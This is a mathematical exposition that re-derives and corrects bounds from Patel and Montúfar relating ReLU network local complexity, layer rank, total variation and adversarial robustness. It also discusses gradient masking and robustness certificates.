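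The Jacobian rank is never larger than the bottleneck rank, but it can be smaller. For example, a map that pushes every point of a picture frame outward onto the frame's outer edge has Jacobian rank 1, because near any point the output can move only along the edge. Its bottleneck rank is 2, because no continuous function can assign a different real number to each point of a closed loop.

Jacot relates both ranks to the weights. Let $R_L(f)$ be the smallest sum of squared parameters with which a network of $L$ layers can compute $f$. Then

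$$\operatorname{Rank}_J(f)\le\lim_{L\to\infty}\frac{R_L(f)}{L}\le\operatorname{Rank}_{BN}(f).$$

The upper bound comes from a network in which a few layers compute the first stage, a few compute the second, and all the layers in between copy $k$ numbers. Copying takes $k$ weights of size 1, so the average sum of squared weights per layer approaches $k$. For the lower bound, Jacot shows that the singular values $s_k$ of the Jacobian at any input satisfy $\sum_k s_k^{2/L}\le R_L(f)/L$. As the depth grows, each nonzero singular value's contribution to this sum approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank. A singular value of 0.01, for example, contributes 0.40 at $L=10$ and 0.91 at $L=100$.

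Two later works extend these results. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proves a similar pair of bounds for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) extends the lower bound to Lipschitz functions but leaves open whether the upper bound also does.

Jacot's theorem concerns the function from input to output, while local rank applies to each hidden layer. The difference matters because Patel and Montúfar prove their results for networks with a single output, whose overall Jacobian rank is at most 1 regardless of the hidden layers' ranks. Local rank is also an average rather than a maximum. If a layer has rank 1 near 99% of the data and rank 50 near the rest, its local rank is 1.49 rather than 50.

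Jacot's follow-up paper, *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023), restricts the Jacobian to directions tangent to the set of possible inputs, whereas local rank includes all input directions. If all images in a dataset lie on a low-dimensional surface, a layer can have a high local rank because it responds to changes that don't occur among those images. LC can be high for the same reason, since it includes boundaries of every orientation, even those that run alongside the data.

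### Rank and compression

Patel and Shwartz Ziv introduced local rank to study how much information a network discards. They start from the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation $T$ of an input $X$ minimizes

$$I(T;X)-\beta\,I(T;Y).$$

Here $Y$ is the quantity to predict and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on prediction and less on compression. If $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian, the best $T$ is a linear function of $X$ plus noise, and the rank of this function rises in steps as $\beta$ grows.

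In one of Patel and Shwartz Ziv's experiments, $X$ and $Y$ have five coordinates each. Two pairs of coordinates have a covariance of 0.1 and three have a covariance of 0.5. If all variances are 1, the formula implies that a pair with correlation $r$ is worth representing only when $\beta>1/r^2$. The rank should therefore be 0 for $\beta$ below 4, 3 for $\beta$ between 4 and 100, and 5 for $\beta$ above 100. They trained a network with a linear encoder on an approximate version of this objective, and its local rank increased with $\beta$ in a distinct jump.

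The link is less clear for images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, local rank again rose with $\beta$, but accuracy fell. The fall in accuracy is odd because a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to predicting the label. In ordinary training without the bottleneck objective, local rank dropped in every layer late in training, both for a three-layer network on Gaussian data and for a four-layer network on MNIST.

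They also prove that deep networks with the smallest possible weights have a layer of low approximate rank. Among networks that classify a training set with a fixed margin, the one with the smallest weights has a layer $l$ for which, in the limit of great depth,

$$\mathrm{LR}^\epsilon_l\le\frac{2\|W_l\|^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\|W_l\|$ is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix. The proof guarantees this only for $\epsilon$ up to the smallest nonzero singular value of that matrix. If one singular value is 1 and 99 are 0.01, the bound is at least 20,000 for a layer whose rank is at most 100. One can allow larger thresholds by multiplying the bound by the square of the largest factor by which the earlier layers stretch an input step. The result would then cover matrices that are only approximately of low rank, which are the likelier outcome of training.

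### The two inequalities of Theorem 5

For a network with $n_0$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers and $n_l$ neurons in layer $l$, Patel and Montúfar state that for any $\epsilon>0$

$$\mathrm{LC}\le n_0\,C_{\text{bias}}\sum_{l=1}^L\sqrt{C_{\text{grad}}^2\,\mathrm{LR}^\epsilon_l+\epsilon^2n_l},$$

$$\sum_{l=1}^L\mathrm{LR}^\epsilon_l\le\frac{1}{c_\eta\,\epsilon^2}\Big[\mathrm{LC}+\bar\xi_\eta+B\,C_{\text{grad}}\,C_{\text{bias}}\Big].$$

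The constants are the same as in Corollary 3. $C_{\text{bias}}$ is the maximum of the noisy bias's density, and $c_\eta$ is the density's value at distance $\eta$ from the center. The correction $\bar\xi_\eta$ accounts for pre-activations farther than $\eta$ from their biases, and $B$ is the expected number of neurons that do not reach the output.

The first inequality implies that LC is low if few singular values reach $\epsilon$ and none is large. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, this inequality becomes $\mathrm{LC}\le n_0C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}}\sum_l\sqrt{\mathrm{LR}_l}$, which contains only the exact rank. The second inequality implies that few singular values can reach $\epsilon$ if LC and the corrections are small.

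In Corollary 3, $C_{\text{grad}}$ only had to be at least as large as every neuron's gradient. The first inequality requires a stronger bound, because $C_{\text{grad}}$ must also be at least as large as every singular value of a layer's Jacobian. For 100 neurons with $z_i(x)=x$, each gradient is 1, but the Jacobian's singular value is $\sqrt{100}=10$ because a unit step in $x$ changes all 100 pre-activations by 1.

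Patel and Montúfar last revised the paper in July 2025, and neither its version history nor its proceedings entry lists a correction to this theorem. The counterexamples and repairs below are new calculations that no referee has checked.

### From low rank to few boundaries

The proof of the first inequality begins with the upper bound from Corollary 3, $\mathrm{LC}\le C_{\text{bias}}\sum_i\mathbb E\|\nabla z_i\|$. To bring in the rank, it uses the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. This norm is useful because one can compute it from either the gradients or the singular values:

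$$\|J\|_F^2=\sum_{i}\|\nabla z_i\|^2=\sum_k s_k^2.$$

At most $\operatorname{rank}_\epsilon(J)$ singular values of $J$ are at least $\epsilon$, and none exceeds $C_{\text{grad}}$. The others, of which there are at most $n_l$, are below $\epsilon$. Summing the squares of the singular values gives $\|J\|_F^2\le C_{\text{grad}}^2\operatorname{rank}_\epsilon(J)+\epsilon^2n_l$. Averaging over the data and taking the square root gives the terms on the right of the theorem, because the average of a quantity is at most the square root of the average of its square.

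The mistake is in the step from the gradient lengths to the Frobenius norm, where the paper claims that $\sum_i\|\nabla z_i\|\le n_0\|J\|_F$. Its derivation uses the matrix infinity norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, but the paper adds these sums over all rows. For a column of 100 ones, the infinity norm is 1, while the paper's calculation gives 100.

The same column gives a counterexample to the inequality itself. The network has one input and 100 hidden neurons, all with $z_i(x)=x$ and bias 0, and $\sigma=0.1$, so $C_{\text{bias}}\approx3.99$. If the data are uniform between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, every data point is very close to all 100 breakpoints, so each neuron contributes almost $C_{\text{bias}}$ and LC is about 398. The rank is 1 and the singular value is 10, so for small $\epsilon$ the published bound is $1\times3.99\times10\approx39.9$, about a tenth of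 the actual LC.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the correct relation, $\sum_i\|\nabla z_i\|\le\sqrt{n_l}\,\|J\|_F$, with the width of the layer in place of the number of inputs. The repaired inequality is

$$\mathrm{LC}\le C_{\text{bias}}\sum_{l=1}^L\sqrt{n_l}\,\sqrt{C_{\text{grad}}^2\,\mathrm{LR}^\epsilon_l+\epsilon^2n_l}.$$

In the counterexample it allows an LC of 399 for small $\epsilon$, so no smaller factor than $\sqrt{n_l}$ would work in general.

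Given a valid $C_{\text{grad}}$, the published inequality follows from the repaired one whenever the number of inputs is at least $\sqrt{n_l}$ in every layer. The networks on which Patel and Montúfar measured local rank meet this condition, and the repaired bound is tighter for them. The published inequality is no longer guaranteed for wide networks with few inputs. With two inputs, as in the rabbit network, the guarantee is lost from five neurons per layer.

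| Network | Inputs | Neurons per layer | Published factor | Repaired factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Gaussian data | 100 | 200 | 100 | 14.1 |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 784 | 14.1 |

The error in the paper's formula for $C_{\text{grad}}$ affects this theorem too. The Jacobian of layer $l$ is

$$J_x\mathbf z_l=W_lD_{l-1}W_{l-1}\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where each $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The formula drops these matrices and takes the norm of $W_l\cdots W_1$. The simplest function for which this goes wrong is

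$$|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x).$$

The two neurons have input weights 1 and $-1$, and their output weights are both 1, so the product of the weight matrices is $1-1=0$. But the slope of $|x|$ is 1 or $-1$, because only one neuron is on at a time.

Patel and Montúfar use the largest norm over all layers. Here it is $\sqrt2$, which is large enough, but with larger outgoing weights it is too small, and the step from singular values to rank fails. This failure alone does not refute the final inequality, because noise on the first layer's biases also blurs the boundaries of later neurons, which lowers their contribution to LC.

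The product of the separate norms is also a valid bound here, because switching neurons off never lengthens a vector, but it is often far too large. For a trained network, the largest singular value that occurs over the data and the noise is a better choice, though one has to measure or bound it separately.

### From few boundaries to low rank

The proof of the second inequality uses the Frobenius norm in the opposite direction. Each singular value of at least $\epsilon$ adds at least $\epsilon^2$ to $\|J\|_F^2$, so $\operatorname{rank}_\epsilon(J)\le\|J\|_F^2/\epsilon^2$. The paper then replaces $\|J\|_F^2$ with the sum of the gradient lengths. This sum is always at least $\|J\|_F$, but it can be smaller than $\|J\|_F^2$ when gradients are longer than 1.

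A single neuron with slope 10 shows that the missing square matters. If $\epsilon=10$, its approximate rank is 1. When the data are very close to the breakpoint and $\eta=\sigma$, the right-hand side of the published inequality is about 0.16.

The nuclear norm $\|J\|_*$, the sum of the singular values, avoids the problem. Each singular value that reaches the threshold adds at least $\epsilon$ to it, so $\epsilon\operatorname{rank}_\epsilon(J)\le\|J\|_*$. One can also write the Jacobian as a sum of $n_l$ matrices that each contain one neuron's gradient and are zero elsewhere. The nuclear norm of such a matrix is the length of the gradient, and by the triangle inequality $\|J\|_*\le\sum_i\|\nabla z_i\|$. This gives

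$$\sum_{l=1}^L\mathrm{LR}^\epsilon_l\le\frac{1}{c_\eta\,\epsilon}\Big[\mathrm{LC}+\bar\xi_\eta+B\,C_{\text{grad}}\,C_{\text{bias}}\Big].$$

The repaired bound implies the published one when $\epsilon \le 1$, because $1/\epsilon$ is then at most $1/\epsilon^2$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the repaired bound is ten times tighter.

Both repairs fit into one chain of inequalities for a single layer:

$$\epsilon\operatorname{rank}_\epsilon(J)\le\|J\|_*\le\sum_i\|\nabla z_i\|\le\sqrt{n_l}\,\|J\|_F\le\sqrt{n_l}\sqrt{C_{\text{grad}}^2\operatorname{rank}_\epsilon(J)+\epsilon^2n_l}.$$

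The two-input example has three neurons and a Jacobian with singular values 1.62 and 0.62. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $C_{\text{grad}}=1.62$, the values are 1, 2.24, 2.41, 3 and 4.24.

The second inequality is correct after this change, but it is not very informative for most networks because it relies on the lower bound of Corollary 3. For example, a layer can have 100 inputs and 100 neurons, where each neuron takes a different input coordinate and has a threshold far below the data. Every neuron is always on, so the layer outputs its input plus a constant. Its rank is 100 and its LC is practically zero, so low LC alone does not imply low rank. The inequality still holds only because $\bar\xi_\eta/c_\eta$ is large when the pre-activations are far from their biases.

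The bound can be loose even when the boundary runs through the middle of the data. For the single neuron with $w=2$, $\beta=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and data uniform on $[0,1]$, LC is about 1. With $\epsilon=1$ and the best choice of $\eta$, about 0.24, the inequality limits the neuron's rank to about 16, but a single neuron's rank cannot exceed 1.

### How far a fall in rank lowers the bound

The result that low rank implies low LC is more useful than the converse, but its bound depends on the square root of the rank. If a layer's local rank falls from 100 to 4, its term in the bound falls by a factor of $\sqrt{100/4}=5$, provided that the width and $C_{\text{grad}}$ stay the same and $\epsilon$ is negligible. With 200 neurons and $C_{\text{grad}}=1$, the factor is 4.1 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and only 1.7 for $\epsilon=0.5$.

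Keeping $C_{\text{grad}}$ the same is a substantial assumption. For example, two layers can each have 100 inputs and 100 neurons but differ in rank. In the first, each neuron receives a different coordinate, so the Jacobian has rank 100 and all its singular values are 1. In the second, every neuron receives the first coordinate, so the rank is 1 and the only nonzero singular value is 10. The repaired bound is $100\,C_{\text{bias}}$ for both layers, and so, approximately, is LC if the data lie very close to all the thresholds. The first layer has 100 boundaries at right angles to one another and the second has 100 parallel ones, but the density is the same.

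The bound falls only if the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ falls. Suppose training starts from 100 singular values of 1 and shrinks 96 of them to almost zero. If the other four stay at 1, $\|J\|_F$ falls from 10 to about 2. If they grow to 5 each, it stays at about 10, and the bound on the layer's boundary density does not fall even though the layer has lost 96 directions. Networks could plausibly do either, since a classifier may need to amplify the few features it keeps to separate the classes.

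Even when the bound falls, LC may not. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every neuron is exactly at its threshold for every data point, and most networks are far from that case. A layer could lose rank while its thresholds move toward the data, and its LC would then rise even as the bound fell. So the theorem is compatible with rank and LC falling together, as Patel and Montúfar observed on Gaussian data, but does not predict it.

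An experiment that reports local rank as an explanation for low LC would therefore need to report the layer's largest singular value as well. A simpler alternative is to measure the average Frobenius norm, which gives the bound

$$\mathrm{LC}\le C_{\text{bias}}\sum_{l=1}^L\sqrt{n_l}\;\mathbb E\|J_x\mathbf z_l\|_F.$$

This bound is at least as tight as the rank-based bound and needs no threshold $\epsilon$, but it no longer shows how many input directions the layer keeps.

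## Proofs linking region density to total variation and robustness

Patel and Montúfar connect local complexity (LC) to robustness in two steps. Their Theorem 7 relates LC to the average steepness of a network over the data. Proposition 6 shows that a network with one input has no adversarial example near a data point if this average is small enough. The first step needs correction terms that are often larger than LC, and the second does not extend to networks with more than one input. The worked examples below are new, as is the bound for functions that are flat somewhere among the data.

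### Total variation as an average slope

Patel and Montúfar define the total variation (TV) of a network $\mathcal N$ as the average length of its input gradient,

$$\mathrm{TV}=\mathbb E_{x,b}\,\|\nabla\mathcal N(x)\|,$$

over the data and over the same random shifts of the biases as in LC. In mathematical analysis the term has a different meaning: the total variation of a function on an interval is the total distance that its value travels up and down. The three-neuron network from the first section rises by 1, falls by 1 and rises by 1 between 0 and 3, so its total variation there in the classical sense is 3. For data uniform on that interval, TV is 1, because the slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere. With one input and uniform data, TV is always the classical quantity divided by the length of the interval. For other data, TV gives more weight to slopes where data are common and none to slopes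 where there are no data.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length and total variation is the average gradient length, so total variation can be small for a function that is very steep in a few places.

### The chain rule at every layer

To derive Theorem 7, let $g_l$ be the part of the network after hidden layer $l$, which turns that layer's outputs $h_i$ into the final output. By the chain rule,

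$$\nabla\mathcal N(x)=\sum_{i\text{ on, in layer }l}\frac{\partial g_l}{\partial h_i}\,\nabla z_i(x).$$

If $C_l$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g_l$, no partial derivative in this sum exceeds $C_l$ in size. The triangle inequality then gives $\|\nabla\mathcal N(x)\|\le C_l\sum_i\|\nabla z_i(x)\|$, with the sum over the neurons of layer $l$. This holds for each of the $L$ hidden layers. Adding the $L$ inequalities and replacing every $C_l$ with the largest one gives

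$$L\cdot\mathrm{TV}\le\max_l C_l\;\sum_i\mathbb E\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|,$$

where the sum now covers all hidden neurons. Corollary 3 bounds exactly this sum in terms of LC. Patel and Montúfar print the result as a lower bound on LC. Solved for TV, and with the corrected form of $\bar\xi_\eta$, it becomes

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\frac{\max_l C_l}{L}\left[\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma\,e^{\eta^2/2\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{LC}+\frac{C_{\text{grad}}}{\eta^2}\sum_i\mathbb E\big[(z_i-\beta_i)^2\big]+e^{\eta^2/2\sigma^2}\,B\,C_{\text{grad}}\right].$$

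Only the first term in the brackets contains LC. The second and third are the corrections from Corollary 3, and $\eta$ again controls the trade-off between the terms.

Using the largest $C_l$ for every layer makes the bound looser than necessary. Dividing each layer's inequality by its own $C_l$ before adding replaces the maximum with the harmonic mean of the constants. For two layers with constants 100 and 1, this lowers the constant from 100 to 1.98.

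### A steep function with no boundary near the data

The network $5\max(0,x+100)$ has one breakpoint, at $x=-100$. For data uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\sigma=0.1$, LC is below $10^{-200{,}000}$, but the slope is 5 at every data point, so TV is 5.

Theorem 7 still holds. The neuron's own slope is 1, the output weight makes $C_1=5$, and $B=0$. The squared distance between pre-activation and threshold is about 10,100 on average. The best choice of $\eta$ is just below 100 and gives $\mathrm{TV}\le5.05$, but almost all of this bound comes from the second term. Multiplying the two weights gives a tighter bound of 5 without using region boundaries. As Patel and Montúfar state it, the inequality at this $\eta$ only requires LC to exceed a negative number.

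The example works because region boundaries determine where the gradient changes but not what its value is. A function with no breakpoints among the data can have any constant slope there.

Theorem 7 also gives a loose bound when a boundary runs through the data. For the single neuron $\max(0,2x-1)$ with data uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\sigma=0.1$, TV is 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 2, but the best bound from the theorem is about 16. The bound is never lower than $\max_l C_l/L$ times the summed gradient lengths, because the proof uses that sum as an intermediate step. Using the gradient lengths directly is therefore a better way to get a numerical limit on TV.

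### When low local complexity does force low total variation

For low LC to imply low TV by way of Theorem 7, the layers after some hidden layer must not amplify their input much, nearly all neurons must reach the output, and the pre-activations must be close to their thresholds relative to $\sigma$. One layer that meets these conditions is enough, because the chain rule gives a bound on TV at each layer separately. If every pre-activation in layer $l$ stays within $\sigma$ of its $\beta_i$, the correction for distant pre-activations disappears, and in a wide network

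$$\mathrm{TV}\lesssim4.13\,\sigma\,C_l\,\mathrm{LC}.$$

Boundaries of such a layer lie near every data point, so its LC can be low only if its gradients are small.

A different condition seems more natural for a classifier. Suppose that there is one input, that the data are uniform on an interval of length $\ell$, and that the function is flat somewhere in that interval whatever the noise. Starting from the flat place, the slope can change only at breakpoints. If no breakpoint changes the slope by more than $K$, then the slope anywhere in the interval is at most $K$ times the number of breakpoints in it. The expected number of breakpoints is $\ell\cdot\mathrm{LC}$, so

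$$\mathrm{TV}\le K\,\ell\,\mathrm{LC}.$$

For $\max(0,2x-1)$, this gives 2 instead of 16. The function $5\max(0,x+100)$ does not meet the condition because it is not flat anywhere in $[0,1]$. With more than one input variable, the same argument works along a straight line from a flat region to a data point, but it requires counting the boundaries on that line. LC includes those boundaries only if there are data along the line, which is unlikely between two images of different classes.

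### Why total variation can rise while local complexity falls

Both conditions depend on the size of the weights after the boundary, which can grow during training. For example, consider a network with ten hidden neurons $\max(0,x-t_i)$, thresholds at $0.05, 0.15,\dots,0.95$, output weights of 0.1 and data uniform on $[0,1]$. With little noise, LC is 10 and TV is 0.5. If training moves nine thresholds beyond the data, places the last one at 0.5 and raises its output weight to 4, LC falls to 1 and TV rises to 2. This is consistent with Theorem 7 because $C_1$ grows from 0.32 to 4.

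Patel and Montúfar observed this case in networks trained on MNIST from a standard initialization, where TV rose late in training while LC fell. They attribute the rise to growing Lipschitz constants, which they estimate from the norms of the products $W_l\cdots W_L$ of the later weight matrices. They treat the largest of these norms as an upper bound, but like their expression for $C_{\text{grad}}$, it can be too low because it ignores that some ReLUs are off. It can also be too high. For example, if the rest of the network computes $10h$ as $\max(0,10h)-\max(0,-10h)$, its Lipschitz constant is 10, but the estimate is 20. Growing Lipschitz constants are a plausible explanation for the rise in TV, but this estimate cannot confirm it.

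More is known about Lipschitz constants before training. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) study networks with $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons and random Gaussian weights. For very wide networks without biases, they prove that with high probability the Lipschitz constant is

$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$$

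up to a constant factor. The gradient at any single fixed input already has a length of about $\sqrt d$. The steepest place in such a network is thus only slightly steeper than a typical one: for four hidden layers, $\sqrt{\ln(4e)}$ is about 1.5. A large gap between TV and the Lipschitz constant would therefore have to develop during training, which the theorem does not cover. Its width condition is also demanding. With 784 inputs and four hidden layers, it asks for several million neurons per layer, up to an unspecified constant, whereas Patel and Montúfar used 200.

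The chain-rule step gives a loose bound at the same initialization. Each neuron's gradient has a length of about $\sqrt{2d/N}$, and the layers after it have a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt N$, so the step gives an upper bound on TV of at least about $N\sqrt{2d}$. The actual TV is about $\sqrt d$. With 200 neurons per layer, the bound is at least about 280 times the actual TV, and Corollary 3 loosens it further.

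The proof by Dirksen and colleagues uses region boundaries similarly to the argument from a flat place. They first estimate the gradient at fixed inputs, then bound how many neurons switch between two nearby inputs, which limits how much the gradient can change between them. An earlier proof by the same group instead counted all possible activation patterns, and its upper bound grew exponentially with depth. The local density of boundaries was more useful here than the total number of regions, but the proof still needed a separate estimate of the gradient.

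They also show that removing all biases from a ReLU network never raises its Lipschitz constant, because far from the origin the biases hardly matter and the network is about as steep as its bias-free version. Training only the biases could push every boundary away from the data and bring LC close to zero, but the global Lipschitz constant would never fall below that of the bias-free network. This lower bound gives no information about the local slopes on which robustness near the data depends.

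### From average slope to adversarial examples with one input

Proposition 6 concerns a classifier with a scalar input that assigns the positive class where $\mathcal N(x)>0$. Suppose $\mathcal N(\bar x)>\gamma$ and the data density is at least $c_\epsilon$ everywhere within $\epsilon$ of $\bar x$. If the total variation satisfies $\mathrm{TV}\le c_\epsilon\gamma$, there is no adversarial example within $\epsilon$ of $\bar x$.

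To prove this, suppose there were one, at $x$. Then $\mathcal N(x)<0$, so the output falls by more than $\gamma$ between $\bar x$ and $x$, and the integral of $|\mathcal N'|$ over that stretch exceeds $\gamma$. TV weights $|\mathcal N'|$ by the data density, which is at least $c_\epsilon$ there, so TV exceeds $c_\epsilon\gamma$. The proof uses the slope at the network's actual biases. If we also average over bias noise, the conclusion no longer follows for the unperturbed network.

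For a density of 0.1 and a margin $\gamma$ of 1, TV must be at most 0.1. This is a severe requirement if the data are uniform, for example on $[0,10]$. The output can change by a total of at most $10\times0.1=1$ over the interval, so a function that exceeds 1 at any point is positive on the whole interval. Any classifier that meets the condition at one point therefore assigns the same class to all the data.

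The proposition is more useful when a gap separates the classes. Suppose half the data lie uniformly on $[0,1]$ and half on $[2,3]$, and the output is 1.1 on the first interval, $-1.1$ on the second and falls in a straight line between them. TV is 0 because the output changes only where there are no data, and the proposition correctly rules out adversarial examples inside $[0,1]$. But it requires the whole neighbourhood of $\bar x$ to lie within the range of the data, so it does not cover an attacker who moves an input from 0.95 to 1.6, where the predicted class is different. In image classification, adversarial examples may well lie where natural images are rare. The density $c_\epsilon$ would then be tiny, and so would the largest TV the proposition permits.

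### Thin spikes with more inputs

With one input, the path from $\bar x$ to an adversarial example covers an interval, which has positive probability under the data. With more inputs, the path is a line of zero volume, and the function can be steep along it without raising the average by much. A spike makes this concrete. Let the output be 1 everywhere except within a distance $r$ of some point $a$, where it drops in the shape of a cone to $-1$. The slope inside the spike is $2/r$. If $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and the data are uniform with density 1, the spike's contribution to TV is

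$$\frac2r\cdot V_d\,r^d=2V_d\,r^{d-1}.$$

With one input, the spike adds 4 to the TV however narrow it is, because the output has to fall by 2 and rise by 2. For $r=0.01$, it adds 0.063 with two inputs, 0.0008 with three and about $5\times10^{-18}$ with ten. The spike also adds little region boundary, since in the plane its outline has a length proportional to $r$. A ReLU network can exactly represent a pyramid-shaped version of the spike. So with two or more inputs, a network can have an arbitrarily small TV and still have an adversarial example right next to a given data point.

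A low TV still limits how many data points have a steep gradient. If TV is 0.01, at most 1% of them have a gradient of length 1 or more, by Markov's inequality. This may be enough for a claim about random perturbations, as long as the perturbed inputs still resemble the data, but an attacker looks for the unusual direction in which the output changes sharply.

### Failed attacks and gradient masking

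For networks with many inputs, Patel and Montúfar offer the weaker argument that low TV makes it harder for projected gradient descent (PGD) to find adversarial examples, because small gradients limit first-order optimization. Even if this is right, it concerns one method of attack and does not show whether adversarial examples exist.

The size of the gradient often does not matter to PGD at all. In the numerical example in the first section, each step changed the coordinates by 0.05 according to the signs of the gradient $(2,-3)$. Dividing the output by 1000 gives the gradient $(0.002,-0.003)$ and exactly the same steps. PGD does fail if the gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction. Consider a data point at $x=0$ and

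$$f(x)=1-100\max(0,x-0.05)+100\max(0,x-0.07).$$

This output is 1 up to $x=0.05$, drops to $-1$ at $x=0.07$ and stays there. An attacker who may change $x$ by 0.1 can cross the decision boundary at 0.06. But the gradient at the data point is zero, so PGD started there never moves.

Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that a network has no useful gradients for generating adversarial examples even though such examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Using attacks that worked around the missing gradients, they broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to 9% or less, and the seventh partially. One of the other two defences, training on adversarial examples found with PGD, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10,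 a collection of small colour images.

Their paper lists five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate.

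In the example above, 20% of random points within 0.1 of the data point are adversarial, so random sampling would quickly expose the problem. Passing all five tests does not prove robustness, however. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list cannot serve as a conclusive test, although others had begun to use it as one for defences that inject random noise.

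PGD can also become weaker as TV rises, because it follows the gradient of the loss. The standard cross-entropy loss for two classes is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin between the correct class and the other. Its gradient is the gradient of $m$ times $1/(1+e^m)$, up to sign. At $m=5$, this factor is 0.0067. Multiplying the output by 10 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but it makes the network ten times as steep and raises $m$ to 50. The loss gradient then shrinks to about $2\times10^{-21}$ times the original gradient of $m$. Single-precision arithmetic may round this to zero, and PGD may no longer work.

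### Certificates from the margin and the local slope

To exclude adversarial examples, one needs a limit on the slope at every point the attacker can reach. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) prove such a result in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Suppose a classifier gives each class $j$ a score $f_j$ and chooses class $c$ at $x$. For any radius $R$, its decision stays the same for every perturbation of length at most

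$$\min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|}\right\}.$$

The proof follows the straight line from $x$ to the perturbed input. The lead of class $c$ over class $j$ shrinks along this line no faster than the largest gradient difference in the ball, so it cannot vanish before the perturbation reaches the length given by the ratio. Hein and Andriushchenko assume a smooth classifier, but the argument also works for ReLU networks, because integrating the gradient along the line still gives the change in output when the gradient jumps.

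One may choose the $R$ that gives the best guarantee. In the flat-then-steep example, $f$ stands for the difference between the two scores, and the margin at the data point is 1. For $R=0.05$, $f$ is constant in the ball, so the certified radius is 0.05, close to the true distance of 0.06 to the decision boundary. The global Lipschitz constant of 100 gives only 0.01. According to Hein and Andriushchenko, an ideal robust classifier is roughly constant over large areas with sharp transitions between the classes, and these transitions dominate a global Lipschitz constant. This description also fits the function that defeats PGD. The classifier is robust if the transitions are farther away than the attacker can move the input. Otherwise it is not robust, and its gradients merely do not reveal the transitions. TV is close to zero in both cases if the transitions contain no data, so it does not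 distinguish them.

Multiplying all scores by a constant changes TV but not the certificate, which depends on a ratio. For example, dividing a network's output weights by 1000 divides its TV by 1000 without changing its decisions or LC. Theorem 7 and Proposition 6 are consistent with this, since $C_l$ and $\gamma$ shrink by the same factor. A change in TV alone is therefore not evidence of a change in robustness. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow, so TV can rise late in training simply because the scores grow. An experiment could correct for this by dividing each input's gradient length by its margin.

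The choice of norm also matters. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the gradient should be measured by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean length used in TV. For MNIST this factor is 28. Random networks come close to the worst case. Dirksen and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of random networks for such changes grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

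Computing a Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so practical certificates use upper bounds. Hein and Andriushchenko derive such a bound for networks with a single hidden layer. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones, and the certified radii were correspondingly larger.

### Tangent sensitivity and geometric complexity

Two older measures also use gradients to describe how a network varies over the data. Daroczy (2020), in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, considers the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which gives the direction in which training on an input would move them. Tangent sensitivity is the matrix of derivatives of this gradient with respect to the input,

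$$\frac{\partial^2 f(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

For a neuron $v\max(0,wx-b)$ that is on, the derivatives of the output with respect to $v$, $w$ and $b$ are $wx-b$, $vx$ and $-v$. Differentiating these with respect to $x$ gives $w$, $v$ and 0, whose squares sum to $w^2+v^2$. Daroczy proves that tangent sensitivity is constant within each activation region. Its average over the data therefore depends on how often inputs fall into each region, while LC depends on how close the inputs are to the region borders.

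Tangent sensitivity is a less direct measure of steepness than TV. With $w=2$ and $v=1$, the sum of squares $w^2+v^2$ is 5. Changing the weights to $w=20$ and $v=0.1$, and rescaling the bias to match, leaves the neuron's function unchanged but raises the sum to about 400. Daroczy was motivated by adversarial robustness, but the CIFAR-10 experiments compare the measure only with the gap between training and test performance, so they do not show whether it predicts resistance to attack.

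Patel and Montúfar note that geometric complexity is closer to TV. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) introduce it in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* as a discrete Dirichlet energy, the average squared gradient length over data points. The square root of this average is at least the average gradient length at the same points, so low geometric complexity guarantees a low average slope there.

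Squaring the gradient length gives steep places more weight, but not enough to detect thin spikes in high dimensions. In an average of the $q$-th power of the gradient length over uniform data, the spike contributes $2^qV_d\,r^{d-q}$, which vanishes as the spike narrows if $q$ is smaller than the number of inputs $d$. Squares are enough for two inputs, but the 784 inputs of MNIST require at least the 784th power, which is in practice the same as taking the maximum. An average over a finite set of data points is weaker still, because a spike between the points does not affect it.

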